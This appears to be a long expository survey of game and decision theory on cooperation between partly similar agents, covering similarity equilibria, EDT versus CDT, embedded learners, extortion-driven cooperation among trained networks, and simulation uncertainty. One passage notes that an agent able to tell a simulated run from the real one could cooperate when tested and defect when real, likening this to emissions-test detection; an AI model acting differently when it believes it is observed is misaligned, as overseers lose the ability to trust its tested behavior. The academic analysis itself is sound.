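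In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, suppose first that both players cooperate and get 2. An agent that switches to defecting expects 3 with probability 1 − *b* and 1 with probability *b*, which comes to 3 − 2*b*. The switch doesn't pay if *b* is at least ½. Now suppose that both defect and get 1. An agent that switches to cooperating expects 2*b*, so the switch pays if *b* is above ½. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above ½, and mutual defection is the only one when it is below. (Lotteries make no difference, except that at exactly ½ every common strategy is an equilibrium.)

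The threshold of ½ is the ratio of what an agent gives up by cooperating to what the other player gains. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, whatever the other does, and raises the other's by 2. The agent loses 1 for certain and gains 2 from a matching change in the other's choice with probability *b*, so cooperating is worthwhile when 2*b* is above 1. If cooperating gives the other player 5 for the same loss, the threshold falls to 1/5, and if it gives 10, to 1/10. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

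Some prisoner's dilemmas have no single threshold, because how much a player loses by cooperating depends on what the other player does. Suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when *b* is at least 1/3, and mutual defection is an equilibrium when *b* is at most 1/2, so between those values the players could settle on either.

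### What "80% similar" means

An EDT agent with the standard payoffs cooperates if the other player's probability of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects. This gap equals *b*, provided that the other player chooses independently whenever it doesn't match. If *q* is the probability that its independent choice is to cooperate, the other player cooperates with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)*q* when the agent cooperates and (1 − *b*)*q* when the agent defects, so the difference is *b* for any *q*.

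But an agent told that its opponent is "80% similar" might instead suppose that the opponent does the *opposite* in the other 20% of cases. Similarity is then the probability of a match, and the threshold for that is 75%, as before. The table gives the thresholds under both interpretations when cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1.

| Benefit to the other player | Otherwise chooses independently | Otherwise does the opposite |
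| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

At 80% similarity, both readings favor cooperating. At 60% with the standard payoffs, they disagree about the 40% of cases where the opponent doesn't match. If it would independently defect in those cases, cooperating is better, with an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 against 1 for defecting. If it would do the opposite, defecting is better, with 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 against 1.2 for cooperating. On the "opposite" reading, no benefit from cooperation is large enough to bring the threshold below 50%, because an opponent that matches half the time and does the opposite half the time is equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever the agent does.

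The rate of agreement alone is even less informative. If two agents each independently defect 90% of the time, they make the same choice in 82% of games, even though *b* is 0.

Kundu and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when their first prompt stated only that a language model was some percentage similar to its opponent. The models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways. The final prompt specified that the similarity was in how the two agents reason and reach conclusions, but the models still differed over what an opponent would do when it didn't match them.

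### The same formula as a moral motive

The economists Alger and Weibull had already used this formula in *Homo Moralis* (2013) to describe people who combine self-interest with a concern to do what would have the best payoffs if everyone did it. They showed that when preferences are private, evolution favors a mixture of the two. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives the version for many players, in which a person values a strategy at the payoff it would bring if each other person independently switched to it with probability κ, the person's "degree of morality". If κ equals *b*, a *b*-similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among such people in which they all use the same strategy.

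The two interpretations lead to different choices against an opponent who is certain to defect, just as altruism and EDT do. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a person whose κ is above ½ still cooperates, because the switch they imagine is hypothetical, while an agent that cooperates only because it expects its opponent to do the same will defect.

When players don't know their opponents' choices, it is hard to tell from behavior whether those who cooperate are moral, superstitious or good at judging how similar they are to their opponents. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) points out that this kind of moral concern has much the same mathematical effect as a false belief that one's action influences the opponent's. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, modelled players who act as if their expectations about opponents varied with their own choices.

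### Larger groups

With more than two players, an agent has to allow for the possibility that only some of the others will make the same change. In a group of *n*, the probability that all of them make it is *b*ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks quickly as the group grows.

Kundu and colleagues use this to limit how much an equilibrium can waste. Let *R* be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any *b*-similarity equilibrium, each player gets at least what the best common strategy would have given them, minus

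*R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹).

In the proof, an agent considers switching to the best common strategy. If everyone else does the same, it gets that strategy's full payoff, and if not, it gets at most *R* less. Its present payoff must be at least as high as its expected payoff from switching, or it would switch. When *b* is 0.95, the possible loss is 5% of *R* for two players, 37% for ten and over 99% for a hundred, which makes the guarantee worthless for a group that large.

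This is a worst case, and particular games can do much better. In a public goods game, each of *n* players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool. The pool grows by a factor α, which is more than 1 but less than *n*, and the players share it equally. A contributor therefore gets back α/*n* of their own unit and α/*n* from each other contributor. Contributing pays if α/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*b*) is above 1, or equivalently if

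*b* > (*n* − α) / (α(*n* − 1)).

With three players and α at 1.5, the threshold is ½. If α stays at 1.5 as more players join, each player's share of a contribution shrinks and the threshold rises, reaching 0.63 for ten players but never exceeding 2/3. If each contributed unit instead returns half a unit to every player regardless of group size, the threshold falls from ½ for three players to 1/9 for ten, because there are more matching contributions and each is worth as much to a player as before.

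An agent may also resemble some members of the group more than others. Everyone contributing is an equilibrium if each player's similarity values with the others add up to at least *n*/α − 1, which is 1 in the three-player example. A player with one exact copy and one complete stranger just reaches this total. The stranger resembles nobody, so its total is 0 and it would stop contributing.

### Stag hunts, chicken and price wars

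In the prisoner's dilemma, similarity makes a good outcome stable that wasn't stable before. In other games it has different effects.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt a stag. Anyone who hunts a hare gets 3 regardless, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Hunting stag together is stable at every value of *b*, since a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 5. Both hunting hares is also a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone gets 0 instead of 3. But a hare hunter expects 5*b* from switching, which is more than 3 when *b* is above 3/5. Above that value, hunting stag together is the only stable outcome, so enough similarity removes the problem of choosing between the two equilibria.

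Chicken is less favorable. In Kundu and colleagues' version, two drivers get 0 each if both swerve and −10 each if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to drive straight on with probability

(1 − *b*) / (10(1 + *b*)).

The probability that each driver goes straight is 10% when *b* is 0 and about 3% when *b* is ½, and it reaches zero only for exact copies. Suppose both drivers always swerve, and one considers going straight with a tiny probability ε. If the other makes the same change, they crash with probability ε², which is negligible compared with ε. If the other doesn't, the first driver gains ε on average. So unless *b* is exactly 1, the expected gain is larger than the expected loss from crashing when ε is small enough.

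The Traveler's Dilemma may have no equilibrium when the players predict each other's decisions. In this game, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Without such prediction, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2, although both would earn more if they both named 5.

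Suppose that *b* is 0.45 and both sellers name 5. A seller who cuts the price to 4 expects 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.1, which is more than 5, so the cut pays. Cutting from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2 pays for the same reason. But at 2, a seller who returns to 5 expects 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, which is more than 2, and the cycle starts again. Undercutting pays whenever *b* is below ½, and returning from 2 to 5 pays whenever it is above 2/5, so there is no equilibrium between those values, even if sellers mix prices. Above 2/3, naming 5 is the only equilibrium.

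The range of *b* with no equilibrium widens as the range of prices grows. If sellers could name any price from 2 to 100, no equilibrium would exist for any *b* between 0.02 and ½, which covers most pairs of agents that aren't very alike. Kundu and colleagues also construct a game resembling rock-paper-scissors that has no equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. Symmetric games with two players and two options always have an equilibrium, but for other games the theory may not predict what partly similar agents will do.

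### Policies that respond to a measured difference

All of this takes *b* as given. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) had earlier modeled agents whose similarity depends on how their designers make them. Two people, the *principals*, each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Each policy receives a number, possibly noisy, that indicates how different the two policies are, and chooses its action based on that number, which is the only information it has about its opponent.

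In the simplest example, each policy receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than the policy's threshold. The number is the distance between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

Suppose one principal lowers their threshold to 0.8. The policies now differ by 0.2, so both readings go up by 0.2. The altered policy cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.6, and its opponent cooperates only if its own noise is at most 0.8. With the standard payoffs, the principal gains 0.4 × 1 by defecting more often and loses 0.2 × 2 because the opponent cooperates less often. The gain and loss cancel out, and with any larger benefit from cooperation the change brings a net loss. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium if both principals choose it. Policies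 with thresholds of 0 or less always defect, and these form equilibria too.

The opponent's cooperation falls half as much as the principal's. The signal therefore has the same effect as a *b* of ½, which is exactly the value the standard payoffs require.

Doubling all the noise doesn't make cooperation harder, because the principals can double their thresholds. The shape of the noise does matter. If the noise has no upper limit, the policies can't always cooperate in equilibrium, because a policy would have to ignore its reading to never defect, and an opponent could exploit that. If the noise follows a bell curve centered on zero and the payoffs are the standard ones, the highest equilibrium threshold is 0. At that threshold, each policy cooperates half the time and has an expected payoff of 1.5.

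The main theorem is a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for programs that read each other's code. Any combination of strategies that leaves each player no worse off than under punishment is an equilibrium for some measure of difference. The measure can be as simple as 0 when the principals submit one agreed pair of policies and 1 otherwise, with the policies punishing each other whenever they receive a 1.

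The theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because that measure needn't have much to do with similarity. For example, a measure that rates two different policies as identical and two copies as different can support an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only two-thirds of the time. A second theorem excludes such measures by assuming that copies always get the lowest readings, that the measure treats both players alike, and that a high reading reveals little about the opponent. The game must also be symmetric, and each player's action must add a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium where neither could do better in another equilibrium without the other doing worse. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's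 policy.

### Learning to use the signal

An equilibrium is of little use to learning systems that never find it. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether small neural networks would find one in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means approximating one mathematical function and defecting means approximating another. Each network scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. The networks took turns adjusting to score better against each other.

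Networks that started from random settings failed to cooperate. Over 26 runs their average payoff was −5.26, slightly worse than mutual defection. Cooperating with similar policies benefits a network only if its opponent already does the same. Otherwise the best response is to defect, so neither network would gain by going first.

The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. In 26 of 28 runs, the pretrained networks reached a partially cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. Pretraining had made them cooperate almost fully, but they quickly unlearned some of this once they began adapting to each other. This is decent evidence that learning systems can sustain such cooperation, but weak evidence that they would discover it, since the pretraining supplied the basic idea. The pretraining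 may also fail in other settings, because telling a copy from a random network is poor practice for telling a cooperative opponent from one that has learned to exploit others.

LOLA, a method in which each learner takes into account how its opponent will learn, sometimes found cooperation without pretraining. But only six of 128 combinations of settings led to some cooperation in at least three of five runs, and settings that worked with one random seed often failed with another.

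### Who measures the similarity

In Kundu and colleagues' model, *b* is one agent's belief about another. The definition doesn't require this belief to be accurate or the same for both agents. In Oesterheld and colleagues' 2023 model, the similarity measurement is part of the game. They suggest that a mediator might provide it, or that the agents might see that their policies came from the same code base.

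As in the program game, a principal's choice *causes* the opponent's response, so even a principal who accepts causal decision theory (CDT) can have reason to cooperate. In Kundu and colleagues' model, however, a CDT agent defects at any value of *b*. They offer their equilibrium as a description of how language models behave, without settling whether it is rational.

In return, the causal model requires the measurement to cover the policies that will actually play. If a principal could replace a policy after the measurement, they would submit a cooperative one, get a low reading and then defect. A score computed in advance from other tasks, like those in Kundu and colleagues' experiments, has this weakness. It can still be good evidence for an EDT agent, but it won't deter anyone from changing their policy.

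### Translucent players

A third reason to expect opponents to react is that decisions can leak. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) imagine two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Each must first discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak, so a firm that plans to sue has to consider that the other may find out and sue too. Halpern and Pass call such players *translucent* and model each one as having beliefs about what the others would do if it switched strategies.

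With the standard payoffs, suppose a plan to defect leaks with probability α, and an opponent who hears of it defects as well. If the opponent would otherwise have cooperated, defecting yields 3 − 2α on average and cooperating yields 2, so cooperating is better when α is above ½. This is the same threshold as for *b*. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, add a probability β that the opponent was going to cooperate. The condition becomes 2αβ > 1, because a leak makes no difference if the opponent was going to defect anyway. When β is 0.8, α has to be above 0.625.

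Unlike similarity, leaks don't rule out bad equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium among translucent players, so mutual defection can persist however likely leaks are. By contrast, mutual defection stops being a *b*-similarity equilibrium once *b* is above ½.

A leak can causally affect the other player's choice, so a CDT agent may cooperate for fear of one, but only if it believes that its plans can leak. In most laboratory experiments plans can't leak, since the players are anonymous and choose at computers. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people cooperate there because they bring beliefs from everyday life, where others often notice a change of plan. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, but they had no direct measurement of α.

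## How an agent learns that others resemble it

In the models of partly similar agents, a prompt states how similar two agents are or a mediator measures it, which leaves open how an agent would find this out on its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could infer its similarity to another from experience.

### Beliefs about a world that includes oneself

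Most theories of learning treat the agent as separate from the world it learns about. Such a *decoupled* agent has hypotheses about its environment, and each hypothesis predicts what the agent will observe after each action. Observations change its confidence in the hypotheses, but its choice of action does not, because the hypotheses don't predict its actions.

An *embedded* agent models itself as part of the world. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, including the agent, and so predicts the agent's next action as well as its next observation. Its own action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in. If *w*(λ) is its confidence in universe λ, then after an action *a* its confidence becomes proportional to

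*w*(λ) × λ(*a*),

where λ(*a*) is the probability of that action in universe λ, given everything that has happened so far.

Before choosing, Meulemans and colleagues' agent makes this update for each action it considers and works out what to expect as a result. This makes it an EDT agent. A CDT agent with the same hypotheses would change its confidence in them only after an observation. Neither agent has to believe that one player's choice influences the other's. Within each universe, the players choose independently given what has happened so far. The correlation comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe is real.

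The approach also avoids FDT's impossible suppositions. An agent that doesn't know which policy it follows can suppose that it follows a cooperative one, without supposing that a particular program returns something other than its real output. But this works only if the agent is uncertain about what it will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code and is certain of every logical truth should already know its action. It would give every other action probability zero, so probabilities conditional on those actions would be undefined, a problem Spohn also had to deal with. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent must give nonzero probability to every possible sequence of actions and observations.

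### Two hypotheses about the other player

Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, in which each player cares only about the current round, so neither can gain by cooperating now to earn later rewards. The agent considers two hypotheses. Either the other player follows exactly the same policy as the agent ("like me"), or its policy is drawn independently from a pool of possible policies ("independent").

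For example, suppose the agent starts with 10% confidence in "like me", and an independent player is equally likely to cooperate or defect in each of the first few rounds. If the agent cooperates in the first round, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it defects, that probability is 0.45. The difference of 0.1 is too small to justify cooperating, so the agent defects.

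The other player is in fact a copy with the same beliefs, so it defects too. A player like the agent was certain to make the same choice, while an independent player had a 50% chance of doing so. The match doubles the odds that the other player is like the agent, from 1:9 to 2:9, and each further match doubles them again.

| Matching rounds so far | Confidence in "like me" | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
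| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.64 | 1.36 |

After four rounds of mutual defection, the agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.82 if the agent cooperates and 0.18 if it defects. These probabilities differ because a player like the agent would take the same action as the agent. The agent's confidence in "like me" is the same whichever action it considers. Both players cooperate in the fifth round and in every round after that, since each round in which their actions match adds to their confidence.

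The difference between the two forecasts always equals the agent's confidence in "like me". This confidence therefore serves as the similarity value *b*, with the same threshold of ½. A CDT agent would learn just as quickly that it was probably facing a copy, but it would still defect because it would use a single forecast for both actions.

An impostor could match the agent's moves for four rounds, then defect in the fifth and collect a payoff of 3. This would work only once, because a single mismatch rules out the hypothesis "like me".

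The agent can also stop gaining evidence before it reaches the threshold. Some policies in the pool defect forever against a player who defects, so after a long run of mutual defection, the agent would expect another defection from an independent player too. If these policies make up 4% of the pool, agents that start with less than about 3.8% confidence in "like me" never cooperate, even though they are copies.

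### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues introduce two new solution concepts to describe where such learning ends. One of them, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, consists of a policy and a set of beliefs for each player. Each player's policy must be the best one according to that player's beliefs, including any belief that its actions are correlated with the others'. Each player's beliefs must give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens, but they may be wrong about what would follow an action the player never takes.

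In an *embedded equilibrium*, all players share the same assumptions about which universes are possible and how likely each one is, and they use these assumptions to judge the actions they don't take. If the assumptions allow only universes in which two players act alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, because a player who considers defecting infers that the other would defect too. If the assumptions hold the other players' policies fixed, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded equilibria.

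The main convergence theorem is about games that repeat forever, in which players see all past actions and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each player

- gives some probability to every possible history (the grain of uncertainty),
- gives some probability to the universe it is really in (the *grain of truth*), and
- always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the players are, with probability greater than 1 − ε, in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their beliefs may be off by up to ε. If they all started with the same beliefs, their play also comes within ε of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

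This doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the copies that defect forever satisfy the theorem too. The result is even weaker when players observe only part of what happens or have to learn their payoffs. An agent convinced that any change of policy would be disastrous will never change its policy, so it never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this wider setting any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. They suspect that embedded agents are especially likely to get stuck this way, because such an agent can treat acting differently as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

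In the wider setting, decoupled agents can also learn to cooperate. A decoupled agent may come to believe, falsely, that its environment copies whatever it does, and then cooperate because it expects this to *cause* cooperation in return. Its behavior is then like that of the embedded agent.

### Hypotheses as complex as the agent

The grain of truth is the hardest condition to meet, because the real universe contains other agents who are reasoning about the agent in the same way. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this condition in 1993 to prove that decoupled Bayesian players in a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium.

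Suppose two players, A and B, each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each calculates a best response based on that list. A's best response may be missing from B's list. Adding it changes B's beliefs and therefore B's best response, which may now be missing from A's list. Each player's list needs to include the best response that the other calculates.

An agent can consider every computable world and still be unable to learn that another agent resembles it. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, includes every computable world among its hypotheses. But no program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI agent.

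In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a way for agents to reason about each other without starting an endless chain of simulations. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where the program can consult the same oracle. An agent can therefore ask the oracle about a player who is asking it about the agent.

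A program could query a reflective oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it answers this program by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and there is no contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

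Agents with access to a reflective oracle can consider every program that uses the oracle as a hypothesis, including the agents themselves. Leike and colleagues used this in 2016 to solve the grain-of-truth problem for decoupled agents. Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to embedded agents and also construct a different oracle, which answers questions about the agents' own predictive model. Reflective oracles assign probability arbitrarily when a program runs forever without producing an output, and the new oracle avoids this defect. However, it requires all the agents to have the same prior beliefs, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

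No real agent can meet these requirements exactly, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to violate the grain of truth. They also acknowledge that all the agents must use the same oracle, which gives them a "precomputed consistency". Some of the agents' understanding of each other therefore comes from the setup rather than from learning.

### Do simple worlds contain similar agents?

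In the example with two hypotheses, the outcome depends on the agent's initial confidence in "like me". Meulemans and colleagues argue from Occam's razor that this confidence should be high. They use the Solomonoff prior, which gives a universe a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. Two unrelated agents then take about 2,000 bits, while two copies take 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the same description twice. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the universe with copies gets about 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of the one with unrelated agents.

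But that figure compares a copy with one particular stranger, while "independent" covers all of the up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strangers with descriptions of that length. Adding up their weights removes nearly all of the advantage. The length of the copying instruction still counts against "like me" and makes its initial odds roughly 1 to 2²⁰, or one in a million. Always defecting, by contrast, is a very simple policy. If it takes 10 bits to describe, it makes up about a thousandth of the pool, and two copies with these beliefs would defect forever. A language in which copying takes fewer bits would reverse the result, and Occam's razor doesn't determine which language to use.

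What Meulemans and colleagues actually prove is more modest but holds for every choice of language. They measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν by

log [*w*(π and ν together) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν))],

which is zero when the agent's beliefs about the two are independent. Under the Solomonoff prior, some pairs have links as strong as one likes. The proof relies on a contrived family of programs that share a component, and a second theorem covers a broader range of programs with shared components. This shows that the agent's hypotheses include strongly linked worlds, but not that such worlds are likely.

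Two agents' choices can also be linked by being opposite. A program that runs the agent's procedure and then reverses its answer is almost as short as a copy, and an EDT agent facing it should defect. Even a strong link doesn't always affect behavior, since Meulemans and colleagues give cases in which linked and unlinked beliefs lead to identical forecasts.

An agent has better reason to expect others to resemble it if it knows how they came about. AI systems may be instances of the same base model, organisms share genes, and agents that face the same task may independently arrive at the same solution. This evidence of similarity doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to describe a copy.

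### What trial and error teaches

Most learning systems don't have explicit hypotheses about universes. They try actions and repeat those that are rewarded, so whether they behave like CDT or EDT agents depends on how they were trained. In 2021 Bell and colleagues introduced *Newcomblike* environments for studying this question. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes them as environments that can respond to what the agent *would* do if its latest observation were different. In a version of Newcomb's problem built this way, taking one box is clearly the optimal strategy, but a learner may still fail to find it.

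Suppose two copies of an agent learn the prisoner's dilemma by playing each other. Both currently cooperate with probability *p*, and each tracks the average payoff from each action.

If the copies randomize independently, defecting yields 1 more on average at every value of *p*, as in the CDT calculation, so both learn to defect. They behave like CDT agents without a concept of causation. If the copies share their random numbers, they always make the same choice, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The same learning method then leads them to cooperate, as EDT recommends.

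A third route is to score whole policies, for example by having each candidate policy play against a copy of itself and keeping the one with the best results. The policy that always cooperates does best against its own copy, so this method selects it even if the copies' random choices are independent.

Learners that first build a predictive model and then use it to choose actions are closer to the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, who chose EDT partly because today's large pretrained models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. But an agent that conditions on its own action won't necessarily cooperate with a copy. If it learned from copies that made their random choices independently, and the history of play already reveals how often they cooperate, its own next action gives it no further evidence about what the copy will do. This is the same reasoning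 as the tickle defence, with the history of play in place of the felt inclination.

Agents may not be limited to CDT and EDT. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) criticizes both for misrepresenting the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

### Cooperation through pressure on each other's learning

Learning agents can also come to cooperate without inferring that others resemble them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models (networks that process a series of events in order) to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each learner played half its games against another learner. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed rule consisting of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each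 of the four possible results of the previous round. The learners weren't told whom they were facing and had to work it out from the moves.

The learners came to cooperate with each other, both with a standard method that has no predictive model and with a new method that predicts the agent's own actions along with everything else. They ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed-rule opponents or told the learners at the start of each game whom they were facing.

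Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent against fixed-rule opponents only. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*: it exploited the frozen agent's habit of adapting, got it to cooperate on unfair terms and took the larger share of the payoffs.
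3. They let two extortionists play each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during the game, and further training reinforced the change.

In the full experiment, the fixed-rule opponents keep the learners adaptable. An adaptable player can be extorted, and when two such players try to extort each other, they end up cooperating. A learner that already knows whom it is facing doesn't need to adapt during the game, which explains why identifying the opponents destroyed cooperation.

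The staged evidence for this mechanism is good, though it comes from small networks and a single game. It is not evidence that the agents reason from their own choices to those of similar players. If they did, telling them that the opponent was another learner should, if anything, have made cooperation easier. Cooperation also arose under the method that has no predictive model, so it doesn't require an agent to predict its own actions.

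The pressure is causal, because what one player does now changes what the other does in later rounds. A CDT agent could therefore respond to it, even with an opponent quite unlike itself. The pressure would disappear in a single round, or between players who care only about the current payoff. Meulemans and colleagues' copies cooperate under those conditions.

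## Not knowing which copy one is

As Lewis suggested, one can predict an agent by seeing what a replica of it does. If the replica can't distinguish its situation from the agent's, the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the replica. A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which of several indistinguishable agents one is, or which of several indistinguishable places or times one is in. An agent can be unsure of this even if it knows everything else about its situation.

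Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds it strange that Lewis and others described prediction by simulation without noticing the problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the problem in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), arguing that a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem would need a model of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. If you might be that copy, your choice might *cause* the prediction. This possibility could undermine the case for defecting even by CDT's standards, because that case assumes that the agent can't affect the other player's choice.

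### A simulation whose choice the opponent repeats

Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma simulates the agent once, sees what it chooses and then makes the same choice. The agent knows this but can't tell whether it is the simulated run or the real one. In either case, it cares only about the real run's payoff. Let *s* be its credence (degree of belief) that it is the simulated run.

If it is real, the opponent has already chosen, and cooperating costs 1. If it is simulated, its choice becomes the opponent's choice. The opponent's cooperation is worth 2 to the real run, raising its payoff from 0 to 2 if it cooperates and from 1 to 3 if it defects. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

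2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1,

which is positive when *s* is above 1/3. With one simulated run, one real run and nothing to tell them apart, the natural value of *s* is ½. The expected gain is then ½, so a CDT agent cooperates. Both runs reason this way, and their two gains of ½ add up to 1, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

The same reasoning leads a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates the expected advantage of doing so as ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction of a person would require such a simulation. If so, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box from a nearly perfect predictor, so the appeal of that choice doesn't favor EDT. Neal would still take both boxes if the predictor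 relied only on statistics about people with similar backgrounds.

### When the argument fails

Uncertainty about being simulated gives a CDT agent reason to cooperate only if the simulated copy cares about the real one. A simulated copy that cares only about itself gains nothing by cooperating, since the opponent will presumably switch it off whatever it does. The agent then has to consider only what it would lose by cooperating if it were the real copy, so it defects unless it is certain that it is simulated. Neal considers such indifference bizarre in a person, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate should care nothing for their own future self either. Kovarik and colleagues point out that the designer of an AI agent, however, may well care only about the real world and instruct the agent accordingly.

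The agent also must not be able to tell whether it is simulated or real. Otherwise it can cooperate when simulated and defect when real, collecting 3 while the opponent gets 0. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests. Even a trivial difference can matter, as in Cooper and colleagues' example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colors. The color doesn't affect how they reason, but each can see which twin they are, so CDT no longer gives them a reason to cooperate.

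It is also not enough to be unsure which copy one is. Two copies in separate rooms may both be unsure, but if each wants the best payoff for itself, each still gets 1 more by defecting. The simulated run has a reason to cooperate because it acts before the opponent does and cares about someone else's payoff. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps think it might be anything that will act exactly as it does, including a prediction that involved no simulation. This would extend the argument to every perfect predictor, but a defender of CDT can reply that a prediction on paper has no point of view that could be the agent's.

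### The absent-minded driver

A single agent with a poor memory can face the same uncertainty. In the absent-minded driver problem, which the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver passes identical exits and can't remember how many he has passed. Tewolde and colleagues give a small decision problem that fits a road with three exits. Leaving at the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and leaving at the first or second is worth 0.

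The driver can't follow the plan "leave at the third exit", because he never knows which exit he has reached. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he instead continues with probability *c* at each exit, he expects

10*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³ = 10*c*² − 9*c*³,

which is highest when *c* is 20/27, or about 74%. The plan is then worth about 1.83.

Copies of an agent are in a similar position to the driver, except that they face the same decision in several places rather than at several times. In both cases, a single plan governs every decision. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that a tester could either copy an agent or reuse the same one after wiping its memory. Conversely, the economist Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as several agents who each make one decision, and *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) proves that a version of the problem based on this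 reading involves no forgetting.

As with the driver, it can be best for copies to randomize. Suppose the opponent runs the agent three times and does what most of the runs did, as the predictor does in one of Neal's versions of Newcomb's problem. If each run cooperates independently with probability *p*, the majority cooperates with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and the real run expects

1 − *p* + 2(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

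The payoff is highest when *p* is about 0.91, where it is 2.04, compared with 2 from always cooperating. Neal argues that results like this refute the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must make one choice, since they do better if they sometimes choose differently.

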